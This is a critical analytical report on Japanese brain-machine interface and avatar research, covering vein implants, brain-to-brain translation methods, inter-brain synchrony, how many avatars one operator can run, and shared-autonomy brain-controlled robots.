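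Grayden's group in Melbourne used stents in a different large vein, at the back of the head, to test whether they could record visual information too. The group recorded from six sheep while showing them pictures of sheep, dogs and flowers. A student from Yanagisawa's laboratory, working with the group, found that the recordings could be used to tell which kind of picture an animal was seeing. Kanai's report does not give the accuracy. The group had less success using stents to stimulate and record at the same time, because the stimulation swamped the recording.

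### How much information is 65.5 percent?

Yanagisawa's group also tested whether a computer could tell from the vein recordings which of a pig's forelegs the researchers had stimulated. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The computer was right 65.5 percent of the time with electrodes in a cortical vein and 48.0 percent with electrodes in the large vein. Kanai's report cites this as proof that the cortical vein is better for decoding, and the result is fair evidence for a comparison between those two positions.

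It is much weaker as evidence for a working interface. One way to see this is to convert the accuracy into bits. A bit is the information in a completely reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If left and right are equally common and the decoder is right equally often for each, the information per trial at accuracy *p* is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

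With *p* = 0.655, this gives 1 − 0.400 − 0.530 = 0.07 bits. A perfect decoder would provide 1 bit, and a coin toss would provide 0. The 48.0 percent from the large vein gives about 0.001 bits.

At 0.07 bits a trial, even an ideal code would need about 14 trials to convey one reliable yes or no. A system that repeated the question and took the majority answer would need roughly 25 repetitions to be right 95 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A decoder with 95 percent accuracy on a single trial provides 0.71 bits, ten times as much.

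The decoder detected the pig's involuntary brain response to an electric pulse, which comes at a known time and varies little. An intention to move has no pulse to mark when it starts, so decoding it may well be harder. However, the researchers had only a few electrodes, and a finished device with more of them over the brain's hand area could do considerably better.

### Devices already in people

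Foreign groups are well ahead in implanting devices in patients. The table shows the main groups' progress in 2025 and 2026, with Osaka's vein device for comparison.

| Device | Where the electrodes sit | Use in people |
|---|---|---|
| Stentrode (Synchron) | Large vein at the top of the brain | Earlier patients have controlled outside devices; new study of ten people with ALS began in April 2026 |
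| N1 (Neuralink) | Flexible threads inside the brain | Human trials under way by April 2025 |
| Connexus (Paradromics) | 421 microelectrodes in the cortex | First long-term implant, in a woman with motor neuron disease |
| UCSF array | 253 electrodes on the brain's surface | Speech and gestures decoded together |
| Ability Neurotech | Implant inside the skull | Approval for long-term use in people with ALS in the Netherlands |
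| **Osaka vein device** | **Small veins on the brain's surface** | **None** |

Synchron is the closest comparison. Clinical Trials Finder's *INdependence Through Endovascular Neuroprosthetic Technology (INTENT)* lists its new study as recruiting. This is still an early feasibility study, so even the leader in this approach is some way from a product. Patients can join only if a brain scan shows that the strip containing the motor cortex is preserved, which excludes the people Ikegawa and colleagues were worried about. Osaka's device would have the same weakness if it recorded from the motor areas for the hand and mouth, as planned.

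Paradromics wants its implant to let patients speak. Neuroscience News' *Clinical Trial Tests Fully Implantable BCI for Advanced ALS* describes how surgeons at Michigan Medicine implanted the wireless device, which sends signals through a unit in the chest, in a patient. The operation was a first step and does not show how well the patient can speak through the device. The Ability Neurotech study will take place in Utrecht, according to the Wyss Center, a Swiss neurotechnology institute. One of its partners is CorTec, whose implant Yanagisawa's group tested in monkeys.

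Academic speech implants still perform best, reaching 62 to 78 words a minute in paralysed people, far beyond anything the project has shown with veins or EEG. These implants require open surgery, however, and Khajehnejad and colleagues stress that many speech decoders get worse over time and need frequent recalibration. They describe electrodes in blood vessels as a trade-off between an easier operation and a weaker, less precise signal. The Osaka team hopes that using small veins will improve this trade-off.

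### When might Japanese patients get one?

In Japan, a surface implant is closer to clinical use than the vein device. In its March 2026 review, JST described a system that lets a person with ALS enter short phrases, which software turns into fuller conversation, and move objects with a robot arm. JST said that a clinical trial was planned from fiscal 2025 and that the team was working on its strategy for Japan's medical device regulator.

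Another document, Osaka University's catalogue of medical projects (2026), describes what may be the same trial. Masayuki Hirata of Osaka University has developed a wireless surface implant with the companies Nihon Kohden and Murata, and founded a company, JiMED, to make and sell it. His group had earlier let a patient with severe ALS control a robot in real time through a wired version. The catalogue says the wireless device has completed preclinical tests and a trial would start in fiscal 2025. It came out in May 2026, after that fiscal year had ended, but still describes the trial as a plan. Neither document reports a first patient.

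The vein device will take longer. Yanagisawa, Sekitani, Nakamura and an entrepreneur founded ivec on 30 October 2025 to develop it, with Yanagisawa as chief executive. They want a device that doctors can insert under local anaesthetic, with a transmitter under the skin of the chest, so that patients can use it at home. According to AMED's summary, the group has carried out more than 30 experiments in pigs, and the next steps are longer safety tests in large animals and preparations for manufacturing.

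In March 2026 the company hoped to begin research in people by about 2029 and a formal clinical trial by about 2031. CSTI's revised target for 2030 requires only a proof of concept and secured funding for later trials. The vein device could therefore meet that target without having entered the kind of trial that regulators require before patients can buy it.

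## Can brains be linked to each other and to AI models?

The caps and implants described above carry signals from a brain to a machine. A link between two brains must also put the signal into the second brain, in a form that means the same thing there. Kanai's project has worked on these problems separately. It has used a computer to translate between estimates of different people's brain activity, moved one person's wrist with another's muscle signals, and partly copied a pattern of activity from one mouse to another. Direct links between human brains, all built elsewhere, have so far carried only very simple signals, such as yes or no.

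### Why a signal cannot simply be copied

The brain's visual areas are in roughly the same place in everyone, but their exact size, position and arrangement of neurons vary. Two people may therefore represent "dog" with different neurons, so a computer linking their brains first has to work out which activity in the second person's brain corresponds to the first person's activity for "dog".

Researchers usually translate between two people's brain activity by showing both people the same pictures and pairing their responses. But every new person must then view the standard pictures, and older recordings made with other pictures are hard to use. In *Unsupervised method for representation transfer from one brain to another*, Nakamura, Kaji and colleagues (2024) tried to translate without paired responses. Kanai is a co-author, and the work came out of Ryusuke Hayashi's task in the project.

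The method assumes that two brains may code concepts differently but that the same concepts are alike in both. In a simplified example, each concept is a point on a sheet of paper. In the first brain, "dog" is at (0, 0), "wolf" at (3, 0) and "car" at (0, 4). Dog and wolf are 3 apart, dog and car 4, and wolf and car 5. In the second brain, the computer finds three unlabeled points: P at (0, 0), Q at (0, 3) and R at (−4, 0). P and Q are 3 apart, P and R 4, and Q and R 5. Only one matching preserves all the distances, so P must be "dog", Q "wolf" and R "car".

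A quarter turn anticlockwise moves each point in the first brain onto its partner in the second. The same turn translates concepts that nobody has matched. If the first person thinks of a fox, at (3, 1), the computer should look for (−1, 3) in the second brain.

To compare possible matchings, the computer multiplies each distance in one brain by the distance between the proposed partners in the other, then adds up the results. The right matching scores 3×3 + 4×4 + 5×5 = 50, and the five wrong ones score between 46 and 49. In the paper's notation, *K* and *L* are the two tables of distances, shifted so that they average zero, and the program looks for the matching π that maximises

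trace(*K* πᵀ *L* π)

If the three concepts were all equally far apart, every matching would get the same score and the method would fail. With real data, many wrong matchings can score almost as well as the right one.

The full method has four steps:

1. A small neural network turns each person's data into 32 numbers per concept, which place the concept on the surface of a 32-dimensional sphere. Training keeps similar concepts close together and makes the network less sensitive to noise.
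2. The program selects 1,600 representative points from each sphere and searches for the best matching. It cannot try every possibility, so for each pair of people it ran the search 1,000 times from different starting points.
3. It calculates the rotation, with a mirror flip if necessary, that best lays one set of points over the other.
4. It adjusts one of the two networks so that the points overlap more closely.

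### How well the translation works

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on nine pairs of artificial networks that recognise images. The two networks in each pair had learned from different halves of a set of 50,000 pictures. A program then used a network's internal activity to identify which of ten kinds of picture the network was processing. Guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. The program was right 63.2 percent of the time using a network's own activity and 60.4 percent using activity translated from the other network. Translation reduced accuracy only slightly, but the two networks had the same design, unlike two brains.

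The results for people varied much more. The researchers used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, from seven people who had watched films, giving 21 pairs of people. They scored each translation by how closely the translated points matched the correct ones, from around 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match. When the program knew which points belonged together, scores could exceed 0.4. Without that information, some pairs came close to their own upper limit, while others scored near zero. The paper gives no figure for people comparable to the 60.4 percent.

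The program could at least predict which pairs would work. The quality of its best matching, which it can calculate without labels, correlated with the final score at 0.84. A practical system could therefore warn users when it had no reliable translation for them.

The main weakness is that the seven people had not thought of individual words while the scanner recorded them, so their responses to words had to be estimated. Researchers had described each second of film in words, turned the descriptions into vectors with a language model called word2vec, and estimated how each person's brain responded to those vectors. They then calculated a likely response to each of 30,000 Japanese words. All seven sets of responses came from the same word vectors, so they probably shared some structure before the matching began. The method could not find a common structure in the raw fMRI signals, which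 varied too much between people and between trials.

### Wrists, monkeys, mice and organoids

Kanai's report for fiscal 2024 describes the project's physical experiments. The simplest linked two people's arms. Yukio Nishimura's group recorded activity in a forearm muscle as one person, the sender, bent a wrist. The stronger the activity, the more rapidly a magnetic coil stimulated the same muscle in the receiver, whose wrist then moved in a similar way. The computers linking the two people communicated over a local network.

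Even when the two movements matched fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.7, the receivers differed considerably in how much movement they felt. At that correlation, the sender's movement accounted for about half of the variation in the receiver's. The experiment did not read or stimulate either person's brain directly. It had a precedent in *Human-to-human closed-loop control based on brain-to-brain interface and muscle-to-muscle interface* (2017).

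Takufumi Yanagisawa's group also worked with the two macaques with long-term surface implants, decoding activity from the surface of a monkey's brain and using the result to trigger electrical stimulation of the cortex. The monkeys responded to the stimulation, and the report concludes that two of them could communicate through it. The report does not include how often messages got through or how many different messages there were.

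A related test is also hard to interpret. When the group combined sounds with brain stimulation, monkeys chose correctly between two options more than 80 percent of the time. According to the report, this shows that stimulation can put speech information into the brain. But the monkeys could also hear the sounds, so a fair test would need to measure their accuracy with the sounds alone and with the stimulation alone.

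Both kinds of link had already been made in animals. The review *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes an earlier experiment in which electrodes recorded one rat's motor cortex during a task and stimulated a second rat's brain, which helped the second rat perform the same task. In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015) combined brain signals from two or three monkeys to move an avatar's arm, but sent no signals from one monkey's brain to another's.

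Hiroaki Wake's group tried to copy a pattern of brain activity from one mouse to another, cell by cell. A fluorescent protein made active neurons glow in the part of the first mouse's brain that handles its whiskers, and a microscope recorded them while the mouse learned to tell sensations apart. Software then paired these neurons with similarly behaving cells in the second mouse, and a holographic microscope activated those cells with light. The group faced the same translation problem as Nakamura and colleagues, but for individual neurons.

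The second mouse's brain activity was about 50 percent similar to the first's, counting the activity its brain produced by itself. Kanai's report doesn't define the measure or say how similar two mice would be without any stimulation, so it is unclear how much of the 50 percent came from the copying. The group aims to transmit information, which the report calls telepathy. That would require the second mouse to do something it could not do before, such as recognise a texture that only the first mouse had learned. The report says the group looked at whether the stimulation caused behaviour but gives no result. In an earlier experiment, according to the same review, researchers sent activity linked to short-term memory from trained rats to untrained ones, and the untrained rats got better at the task.

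Wake's most ambitious plan is to use outside brain tissue as an extra processor and return its output to the original brain. His group grew brain organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue, from stem cells, then grafted them into mice and triggered neural activity. This is an early step, because the report does not describe the tissue processing information for the mice.

A less invasive plan fell behind schedule. Misako Komatsu's group wanted marmosets to communicate through avatars, but had trouble building an avatar it could connect to the animals' brain signals. The group instead made a virtual marmoset from video and sound, and recorded two animals' brain activity while they interacted with it.

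### What happens to two brains on a video call

Jun Rekimoto's group studied how people's brain rhythms sometimes become slightly more synchronised when they talk or work together. In *Conditions for Inter-brain Synchronization in Remote Communication*, Lai, Amano and colleagues (2025) asked how much delay there could be before this effect was lost. Eleven pairs of acquaintances discussed Aesop's fables for three minutes at a time, either face to face or by video from separate rooms. Each person wore an EEG cap with eight electrodes.

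To measure synchrony, think of each brain rhythm as the hand of a clock. If the angle between the two hands stays the same, the phase-locking value is 1. If the angle varies at random, the value is close to 0. With θₙ as the angle in the *n*th of *N* stretches of recording, it is

PLV = (1/*N*) | Σₙ exp(*i*θₙ) |

The researchers compared the real values with values from shuffled recordings, in which they paired one person's EEG with the other's from a different moment. The equipment took about 180 milliseconds to process sound and pictures, so the total delay was longer than the one they added.

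| Condition | Approximate total delay | Synchrony, 8–12 hertz | Synchrony, 13.5–29.5 hertz | Higher than shuffled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | None | 0.02612 | 0.02563 | Yes |
| Video, no added delay | 180 ms | 0.02565 | 0.02558 | Yes |
| Video, 150 ms added | 330 ms | 0.02532 | 0.02530 | Yes |
| Video, 300 ms added | 480 ms | 0.02526 | 0.02548 | Yes |
| Video, 450 ms added | 630 ms | 0.02387 | 0.02421 | No |
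| Video, 600 ms added | 780 ms | 0.02420 | 0.02411 | No |
| Resting in the same room | – | 0.02391 | 0.02444 | No |

Lai and colleagues put the limit at 450 milliseconds, but synchrony had already disappeared at that setting. Including processing time, synchrony was lost somewhere between about 480 and 630 milliseconds.

The effect is also very small. In the slower rhythm, talking face to face and resting differed by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The statistics overstate the evidence. The test comparing the six talking conditions gave a value of 220 for the slower rhythm, but the value could not have exceeded 65 if the analysis had used one average per pair and condition. The analysis must have treated many measurements from the same pair, probably from different electrodes, as independent. The sudden drop is interesting but needs repeating with more people.

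Even a large, reliable effect would not mean that thoughts had passed between the brains. Two people listening to the same song on different radios may tap their feet in time without sending anything to each other. Similarly, people in a conversation hear the same words and respond to the same pauses. Kanai's report argues that separate rooms rule out shared surroundings as the cause. Separate rooms do rule out causes such as a noise in the room, but the conversation still reached both people through earphones and screens.

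Synchrony also has no readable content, so the phase-locking value might show that two people are engaged in a discussion, but not which fable they are discussing. The fall in synchrony may simply reflect a worse conversation, since some participants complained that the delay made them talk over each other.

This could still help judge the quality of a call. Ten of the 22 participants never noticed a delay, so brain recordings might detect a problem that people do not report. Kanai's report suggests using synchrony to measure how well people work together through avatars, and raises the possibility of synchrony between a person and an AI system.

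### AI models as a common code

Translating between every pair of brains quickly becomes impractical. Ten people would need 45 two-way translators, one for each pair. With a single shared code, they would need only ten, one for each person. The internal representations of AI models are an obvious candidate for this code because they place related words and pictures close together, and other software can use them directly.

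Yanagisawa's picture search already does half of this by turning brain activity into a CLIP vector. In principle, the same vector could go to an image generator, a robot or a device that stimulates another brain. His group has also tried to make such vectors match brain activity more closely by adjusting a model's internal space to fit fMRI recordings of people looking at pictures. They found that this improved the decoding of pictures from other kinds of brain recording.

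Emotions are a harder test because people express them in several ways. Kiyokawa and Hayashi (2024) represented emotions as vectors derived from facial expressions, language, and a multimodal model trained on images and text. For each source, they calculated how similar every emotion was to every other, then did the same with activity in 360 brain regions and compared the patterns. The brain data came from *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*, an earlier study in which people watched silent videos.

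Across the whole brain, the best match was CLIP, a multimodal model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. Some individual regions were closer to the pattern from faces, and others to the pattern from language. The size of CLIP's training set may have helped, as well as the combination of images and text. The model's design is a less likely explanation, because a newer kind of language model trained only on text did about as well as older ones.

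This supports the idea of a common code, since a person and a model can arrange emotions in similar ways without anyone designing them to. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar correspondence for colours. But similar arrangements fall far short of a working link, and Kiyokawa and Hayashi did not send an emotion between a brain and a model.

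In JST's dialogue with Matsushima, Kanai hoped that brain links would let people share intuitive sensations that neither words nor images can express. A code based on words and pictures, such as CLIP, may lose those sensations. For example, someone's memory of a particular dog, with its smell and the feel of its coat, could reach the other person as little more than "dog".

Hayashi's group has started to study information other than words. It used generative AI to make pictures of objects with different degrees of translucency, a quality that is difficult to describe. It could then estimate how translucent an object was from the activity of a macaque's neurons. The group also built an on-screen macaque whose facial expressions depend on a few internal settings of a generative model. Those settings seem to correspond well to activity in a real macaque's brain, which could eventually let brain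 signals control an avatar's face.

### What people have sent each other

Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014) describe the first direct link between human brains in *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*. They used EEG to detect when one person imagined moving a hand while playing a computer game. The system then sent a signal over the internet to a magnetic coil above another person's motor cortex, and that person's hand moved without the person feeling any wish to move it.

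In the same year, Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues (2014), in *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, sent whole words. Magnetic stimulation of the brain made the receiver see flashes of light, which the receiver translated into words using a code agreed beforehand, rather like Morse. The exchange was not live, because the researchers recorded the sender first and played the signals to receivers later.

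In *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind*, Stocco, Prat and colleagues (2015) made the link interactive. Five pairs played a guessing game from buildings about a mile apart. The person answering looked at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, and EEG showed which one. For "yes", a magnetic pulse made the person asking see a flash, and for "no" the pulse was too weak to cause one. Three answers were enough to identify one object out of eight. The pairs identified the right object much more often than in control games, where a hidden plastic spacer made the stimulation ineffective.

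Each answer carried at most one bit and could take up to 20 seconds, and 38 percent of answers took the full 20. Saying "yes" aloud takes less than a second. The EEG detected which light the person was looking at, not the thought of a shark or a bat.

In *Non-invasive transmission of sensorimotor information in humans*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017) replaced the magnetic coil with focused ultrasound. The sender again chose between two signals, this time by imagining moving the left or right hand, and the ultrasound stimulated the brain area for touch in one of the receiver's hands.

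*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) connected three people's brains at a time. Two senders could see where a falling block had to fit, and they told a receiver, who could not see this, whether to rotate it. Five groups made the right move 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the researchers corrupted one sender's messages, the receivers learned to rely on the other sender. Even then, the mutual information between the reliable sender's decisions and the receiver's was only 0.34 bits out of a possible 1.

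Progress in linking human brains seems to have been slow since then. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a review from January 2026, still uses the experiments by Grau's and Jiang's groups as its examples of communication between human brains. In a newer experiment, described in *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* (2025), a person used EEG to steer two mice with implanted electrodes, choosing from eight commands. Each command carried up to three bits, but the mice received instructions to turn and could not reply.

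None of these experiments sent a mental image, a sentence in the sender's inner voice or an emotion that the receiver then felt. Reading the brain is still an obstacle, although implants can already decode attempted speech, and putting information into the brain is much harder. A coil outside the head affects many neurons at once, and the most detailed result it can produce is roughly a flash or a twitch. Wake's light patterns are far more precise, but they require neurons with added proteins and a microscope that can image those neurons.

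Patients who already have electrodes in their brains may help researchers learn how to link brains. In three people, Yanagisawa's group stimulated the brain's main area for touch together with the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain. This produced a natural sensation that stimulating the touch area alone did not. Linking two such patients is still an idea for the future. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* (2026) raises the possibility that two people recovering from strokes could one day benefit from connected implants, as a therapy they do together.

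## How does one person control many avatars, and how much does the AI do?

A brain signal that carries only one or two bits of information can still produce a useful action if the machine works out the details. The same division of labour lets one person run several avatars, and in Goal 1's trials one operator has run up to 20 on simple tasks. With Araya's latest brain-controlled robot, the user chooses an object and one of two actions, and the AI makes all the movements. But as the AI does more, it becomes less clear why an avatar needs an operator, and Goal 3 of the same program now funds robots that should eventually work without one.

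### Shared control

Under shared control, a person and a machine split a task. A reception avatar might greet visitors and answer common questions by itself, then call its operator when someone asks about a lost passport. The operator takes over the conversation, deals with the problem and hands control back. Between calls, the operator can look after other avatars.

Shared control also helps when there is only one robot. *Integrating Open-World Shared Control in Immersive Avatars* (Naughton, Nam and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that lets an operator switch between direct, shared and fully automatic control. In a study of 19 people, operators with the system finished a range of tasks significantly faster and more reliably than those without it.

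The weak point is the call for help, because an avatar that does not detect its own failure will not make one. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026) describes this limitation in Araya's latest robot arm. The arm's software estimates how much of a task it has completed but cannot detect a failure, so the arm resets after 40 seconds. This is fine when the user is sitting beside the arm, but less so when the operator is busy with nineteen other avatars.

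### How many avatars can one person run?

Suppose an avatar works alone for nine minutes and then needs its operator for one. It needs help 10 percent of the time, so one person can run ten at most. Roboticists call this number the fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on robot swarms, gives the usual formula:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

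Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops too far. Here the formula gives (9 + 1) / 1 = 10.

In practice the limit is lower, because two avatars will sometimes need help at once. A standard queueing model, originally for one mechanic looking after several machines, shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of time each of *n* avatars needs help, and *r* = *p*/(1 − *p*). If calls come at random and vary randomly in length, the operator is free for a share of the time equal to

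*P*₀ = 1 / Σₖ [*n*!/(*n* − *k*)!] *r*ᵏ, with *k* running from 0 to *n*

and the average number of avatars stuck waiting is *n* − (1 − *P*₀)/*p*.

| Each avatar needs help | Fan-out | Waiting, out of 5 | Waiting, out of 10 | Waiting, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 10 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 10.0 |
| 5% of the time | 20 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 2% of the time | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

If each avatar needs help 10 percent of the time, increasing their number from 10 to 20 mostly lengthens the queue for the operator's help. An operator can run 20 comfortably only if each needs help about 2 percent of the time.

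Experiments suggest that the number of robots one person can control depends heavily on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an early study in which people sent simulated robots on a search, and the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Araya got a much higher number with an easier task. In *A multi-user multi-robot multi-goal multi-device human-robot interaction manipulation benchmark* (2025), Yoshida, Dossa and colleagues had 50 people tell simulated robot arms which colour of block to put away. Using a mouse and keyboard, one person finished in 106 seconds with four arms and 123 seconds with 16. Adding a second person did not make the 16 arms faster. Each command took well under a second and kept an arm busy for about 25 seconds, and the arms never failed, so one person could probably have managed dozens.

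People who cannot use a mouse would control fewer avatars. Controlling the four arms with an eye tracker and muscle sensors took 133 seconds, and 29 percent of commands were invalid, compared with 0.5 percent with a mouse and keyboard. Practice might narrow this gap, since the participants had never used the equipment before.

### Twenty avatars, or a thousand

Ishiguro's project has gone furthest in running many avatars at once. According to JST's review of March 2026, one operator has run up to 20 avatars, and ten in a trial at a Dubai shopping centre. Goal 1's original target was ten avatars, but it also required them to work with the same speed and accuracy as a single avatar, and JST does not report either measure. According to the Cabinet Office's text of CSTI's decision, the 20 avatars were doing simple tasks.

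By the fan-out formula, each of those 20 avatars could take up no more than 5 percent of the operator's time. The software must therefore have done nearly all the work, unless some avatars stood idle or the operator sent one command to several at once. JST does not report how often the operator stepped in, which would best show how far shared control has progressed.

Official documents also differ on the largest number of avatars. JST describes a platform that can run 1,000 avatars of different kinds. According to CSTI, the project connected more than 100 avatars doing different tasks, and reached 1,000 only in simulation. Both accounts can be true if the software can handle 1,000 connections but nobody has connected 1,000 working avatars to it. The number of avatars is a poor guide to how many operators they need. If each avatar needed help 5 percent of the time, 1,000 avatars would need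 at least 50 operators.

Some of the avatars have no operator. *Public Evaluation on Potential Social Impacts of Fully Autonomous Cybernetic Avatars* (2025) reports a demonstration of such avatars that give physical help and a survey of the public about them. Both took place at Avatar Land, a large public trial the project held in Osaka in September 2024. A fully autonomous avatar is hard to tell from an ordinary robot. In Dubai the project kept the operator, and ATR says one aim of the joint research there is to use a large language model to help one person control several avatars.

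The longest trial was at the Osaka world exposition. ATR's *The "Avatar Symbiotic Society" project, Social Field Experiment at the EXPO 2025* dates it from 13 April to 13 October 2025, or 184 days. JST's review gives 12 hours of operation a day, which makes about 2,200 hours in total. This is good evidence that the platform is reliable, but weaker evidence about shared control, since JST does not report how many operators there were or what share of the time they were in control.

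The program has also tried having up to three people operate one avatar. This uses more labour, but it lets people combine their abilities. In Minamizawa's project, two people ran one avatar to decorate pancakes, according to JST's *Designing a co-created CA society that expands diversity and inclusivity*. In the city of Fujisawa, a person with a disability acted as a tour guide through a robot on a cart while someone else drove the cart.

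### The robot café

Minamizawa's project works with a Tokyo café where disabled people serve customers through robots called OriHime. The workers, known as pilots, operate the robots from home or hospital. On a normal shift, each pilot runs one robot, so customers deal with a different pilot at the door, at the desk, at the table and when their drinks arrive.

Some pilots found this frustrating and began trying out two robots at once after closing time. Barbareschi, Kawaguchi and colleagues then worked with six pilots to build a system that let each pilot follow one group of customers through all four robots, which they describe in *"I am both here and there": Parallel Control of Multiple Robotic Avatars* (2023). The software did little by itself. The serving robot could follow lines on the floor, and the pilots triggered gestures with buttons. The researchers tested the system for one hour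 with 24 customers at six tables.

The pilots said they had more control over their work, and customers liked dealing with the same person throughout. But all six pilots found controlling more than one robot mentally demanding. One was chatting at a table through one robot when a passing customer waved at her other robot. She could not reply without breaking off her conversation, and the customer had no way of knowing why she didn't respond.

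The trial was less parallel than "four robots each" suggests, because the pilots took turns with the robots at the door, at the desk and on serving duty. Six people shared about nine robots. The labour saving could still be large, since a normal shift uses seven pilots for three tables and the trial used six pilots for six tables. However, the groups arrived five minutes apart, 16 of the 24 customers had been to the café before, and the one-hour trial was too short to show whether people could work like this every day. The project ran a longer trial in 2023 and later had one person control up to five avatars, but JST reports no comparable staffing figures.

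The number of people working at the café is also unclear. Barbareschi and colleagues give 65, and JST's progress report gives 77. On a single page of its 2026 review, JST puts the current number at both more than 60 and more than 100, and the total to date at 180, counting the travelling cafés. Some pilots work every day and others once a month, so the count depends partly on who is considered a current worker. These figures therefore don't show that the workforce nearly tripled.

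### Brain-controlled robots

Kai Arulkumaran's group at Araya applied shared control to systems for people who cannot use a mouse or a touchscreen. *A comparison of visual and auditory EEG interfaces for robot multi-stage task control* (Arulkumaran, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version in which users picked a location and an object by EEG, and a robot arm did the rest. Some users did better when they saw the choices and others when they heard them.

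The group then tested how much the robot should do by itself. For *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), 15 pairs of healthy people used robots to fetch food and drink in a simulated kitchen. The last row of the table applies the fan-out formula to the average times, but it is only a rough guide because each person ran only one robot.

| | Mostly manual | Shared | Fully automatic |
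|---|---|---|---|
| What the user decides | Every turn, object and action | Destination, object and action | Which food and drink |
| Successful tasks | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Time to finish | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Time spent giving commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Implied fan-out | 1.9 | 3.0 | 8.8 |

Manual control was close to unusable. Full automation was much faster and less tiring, and most people preferred it, but it relied on EEG to choose the meal. In offline tests, the EEG decoder was right only 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing between two options. None of the fully automatic tasks ran out of time, so the five failures must have been wrong orders. In the shared version, users first picked the object with an eye tracker, which left less room for EEG errors. The shared version had 12 successes and full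 automation had 10, a difference too small to show that the shared version was more reliable.

It is unclear whether the EEG contributed much. The decoder chose between two options, and users who saw the wrong one could clench their jaw to switch. The software recognised a clench 96 percent of the time, so if users corrected every mistake, they would get the right option about 96 percent of the time even if a coin toss replaced the EEG. In practice, they evidently missed some mistakes. Some of the people who most need a brain-machine interface could not make these corrections at all, because they cannot clench their jaws.

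Zhang and colleagues moved from the simulated kitchen to a real robot arm. The user wears an EEG cap and a headset that overlays text on the room. Bringing a mug to the mouth takes four steps:

1. The user looks at the mug for three seconds, and the headset shows its name.
2. The words "Place" and "Use" appear to the left and right. The user imagines pushing with the left arm for "Place" or pulling with the right for "Use".
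3. The headset shows the chosen command for five seconds. Looking away switches to the other one.
4. An AI model takes images from three cameras and moves the arm.

Eighteen healthy people used the arm to drink, put a spoon in a drawer and put a plate in an oven. They completed all 144 steps, and the arm had to repeat only two. This is an impressive result for a robot that started from a publicly available model and learned from about 90 minutes of demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about brain reading. The EEG decoder was right 70 percent of the time in offline tests and 86 percent in use, but the second figure includes corrections made by looking away. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that eye tracking alone could have handled every input. They kept the EEG because earlier research suggests that spreading commands over several inputs reduces the user's workload.

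The AI controlled nearly all of the arm's movement. Bringing the mug to the user's face took about 18 seconds, and in that time the model sent some 225 small movement commands. The user specified only an object and one of two words. Even so, the arm was moving only 34 to 39 percent of the time, and most of the rest was spent choosing, confirming and resetting, so a user could hardly have run two such arms at once. At this stage, a faster way to give commands would help more than a more capable robot.

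### Whose words and actions are these?

In Zhang's system the user decides what happens and the AI works out how to do it. The five-second display gives the user a chance to object before anything moves. It is reasonable to call the result the user's action, much as a taxi passenger decides where to go by giving the driver an address.

How much control people want is less certain. In the kitchen study, questionnaire scores for feeling in control varied with the level of automation, but no two levels differed significantly. Douglas and colleagues suggest that shared control preserves this feeling better than full automation. This is plausible but not yet established, and their participants were healthy people in a short experiment. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users wanted more control even though the automatic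 system performed better.

Two of the program's demonstrations involve people with ALS. In one, Brain Body Jockey, a joint effort by Kanai's and Minamizawa's projects, they control a robot hand through a brain-machine interface. JST presents it as an extension of their physical abilities but does not report how accurate the control is or how much of the movement the software generates. Without those figures, we can't tell whether a person is steering the hand or starting a programmed movement.

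The other demonstration is the implant system that uses software from Ishiguro's project to expand a patient's short phrases into fuller conversation, which an avatar can then speak. This could make conversation much less exhausting for someone who types slowly, but it raises the harder question of whether the words the AI adds match what the person meant. If the person types "tired tomorrow", the software could produce "I'm tired, can we do this tomorrow?" or "I'll be tired tomorrow". Both sound natural, and a listener would have no reason to doubt either.

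Ishiguro's project has also developed what it calls moral computing, which rewrites an operator's speech in more polite language while keeping the intended meaning. This suits a shop assistant, but a patient may want to be blunt with a doctor, and making speech more polite can change its meaning. JST does not say whether the conversation system for patients uses this feature.

JST gives no figures for how often the expanded sentences match what the patient meant. Researchers could measure this by having patients accept or reject each sentence before the avatar speaks it. They could also feed the system random input. If it still produced fluent, plausible replies, fluency would not be evidence that a reply came from the patient. Sasai's email system was safer in this respect because ChatGPT wrote several drafts and the user picked one, although the user could choose only from those drafts.

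### Goal 3 and robots without operators

In its first five years, Goal 3 funded 11 projects with 26.3 billion yen, nearly as much as Goal 1. They ranged from care robots to machines for building a base on the moon.

Goal 3's review in 2025 went much worse than Goal 1's. JST's *External Program Evaluation for Goal 3, Fiscal 2025* praised individual results but found that the projects had worked largely on their own and had not absorbed the director's central idea, that AI and robot bodies should develop together. The reviewers were unsure whether the program would meet some of its milestones.

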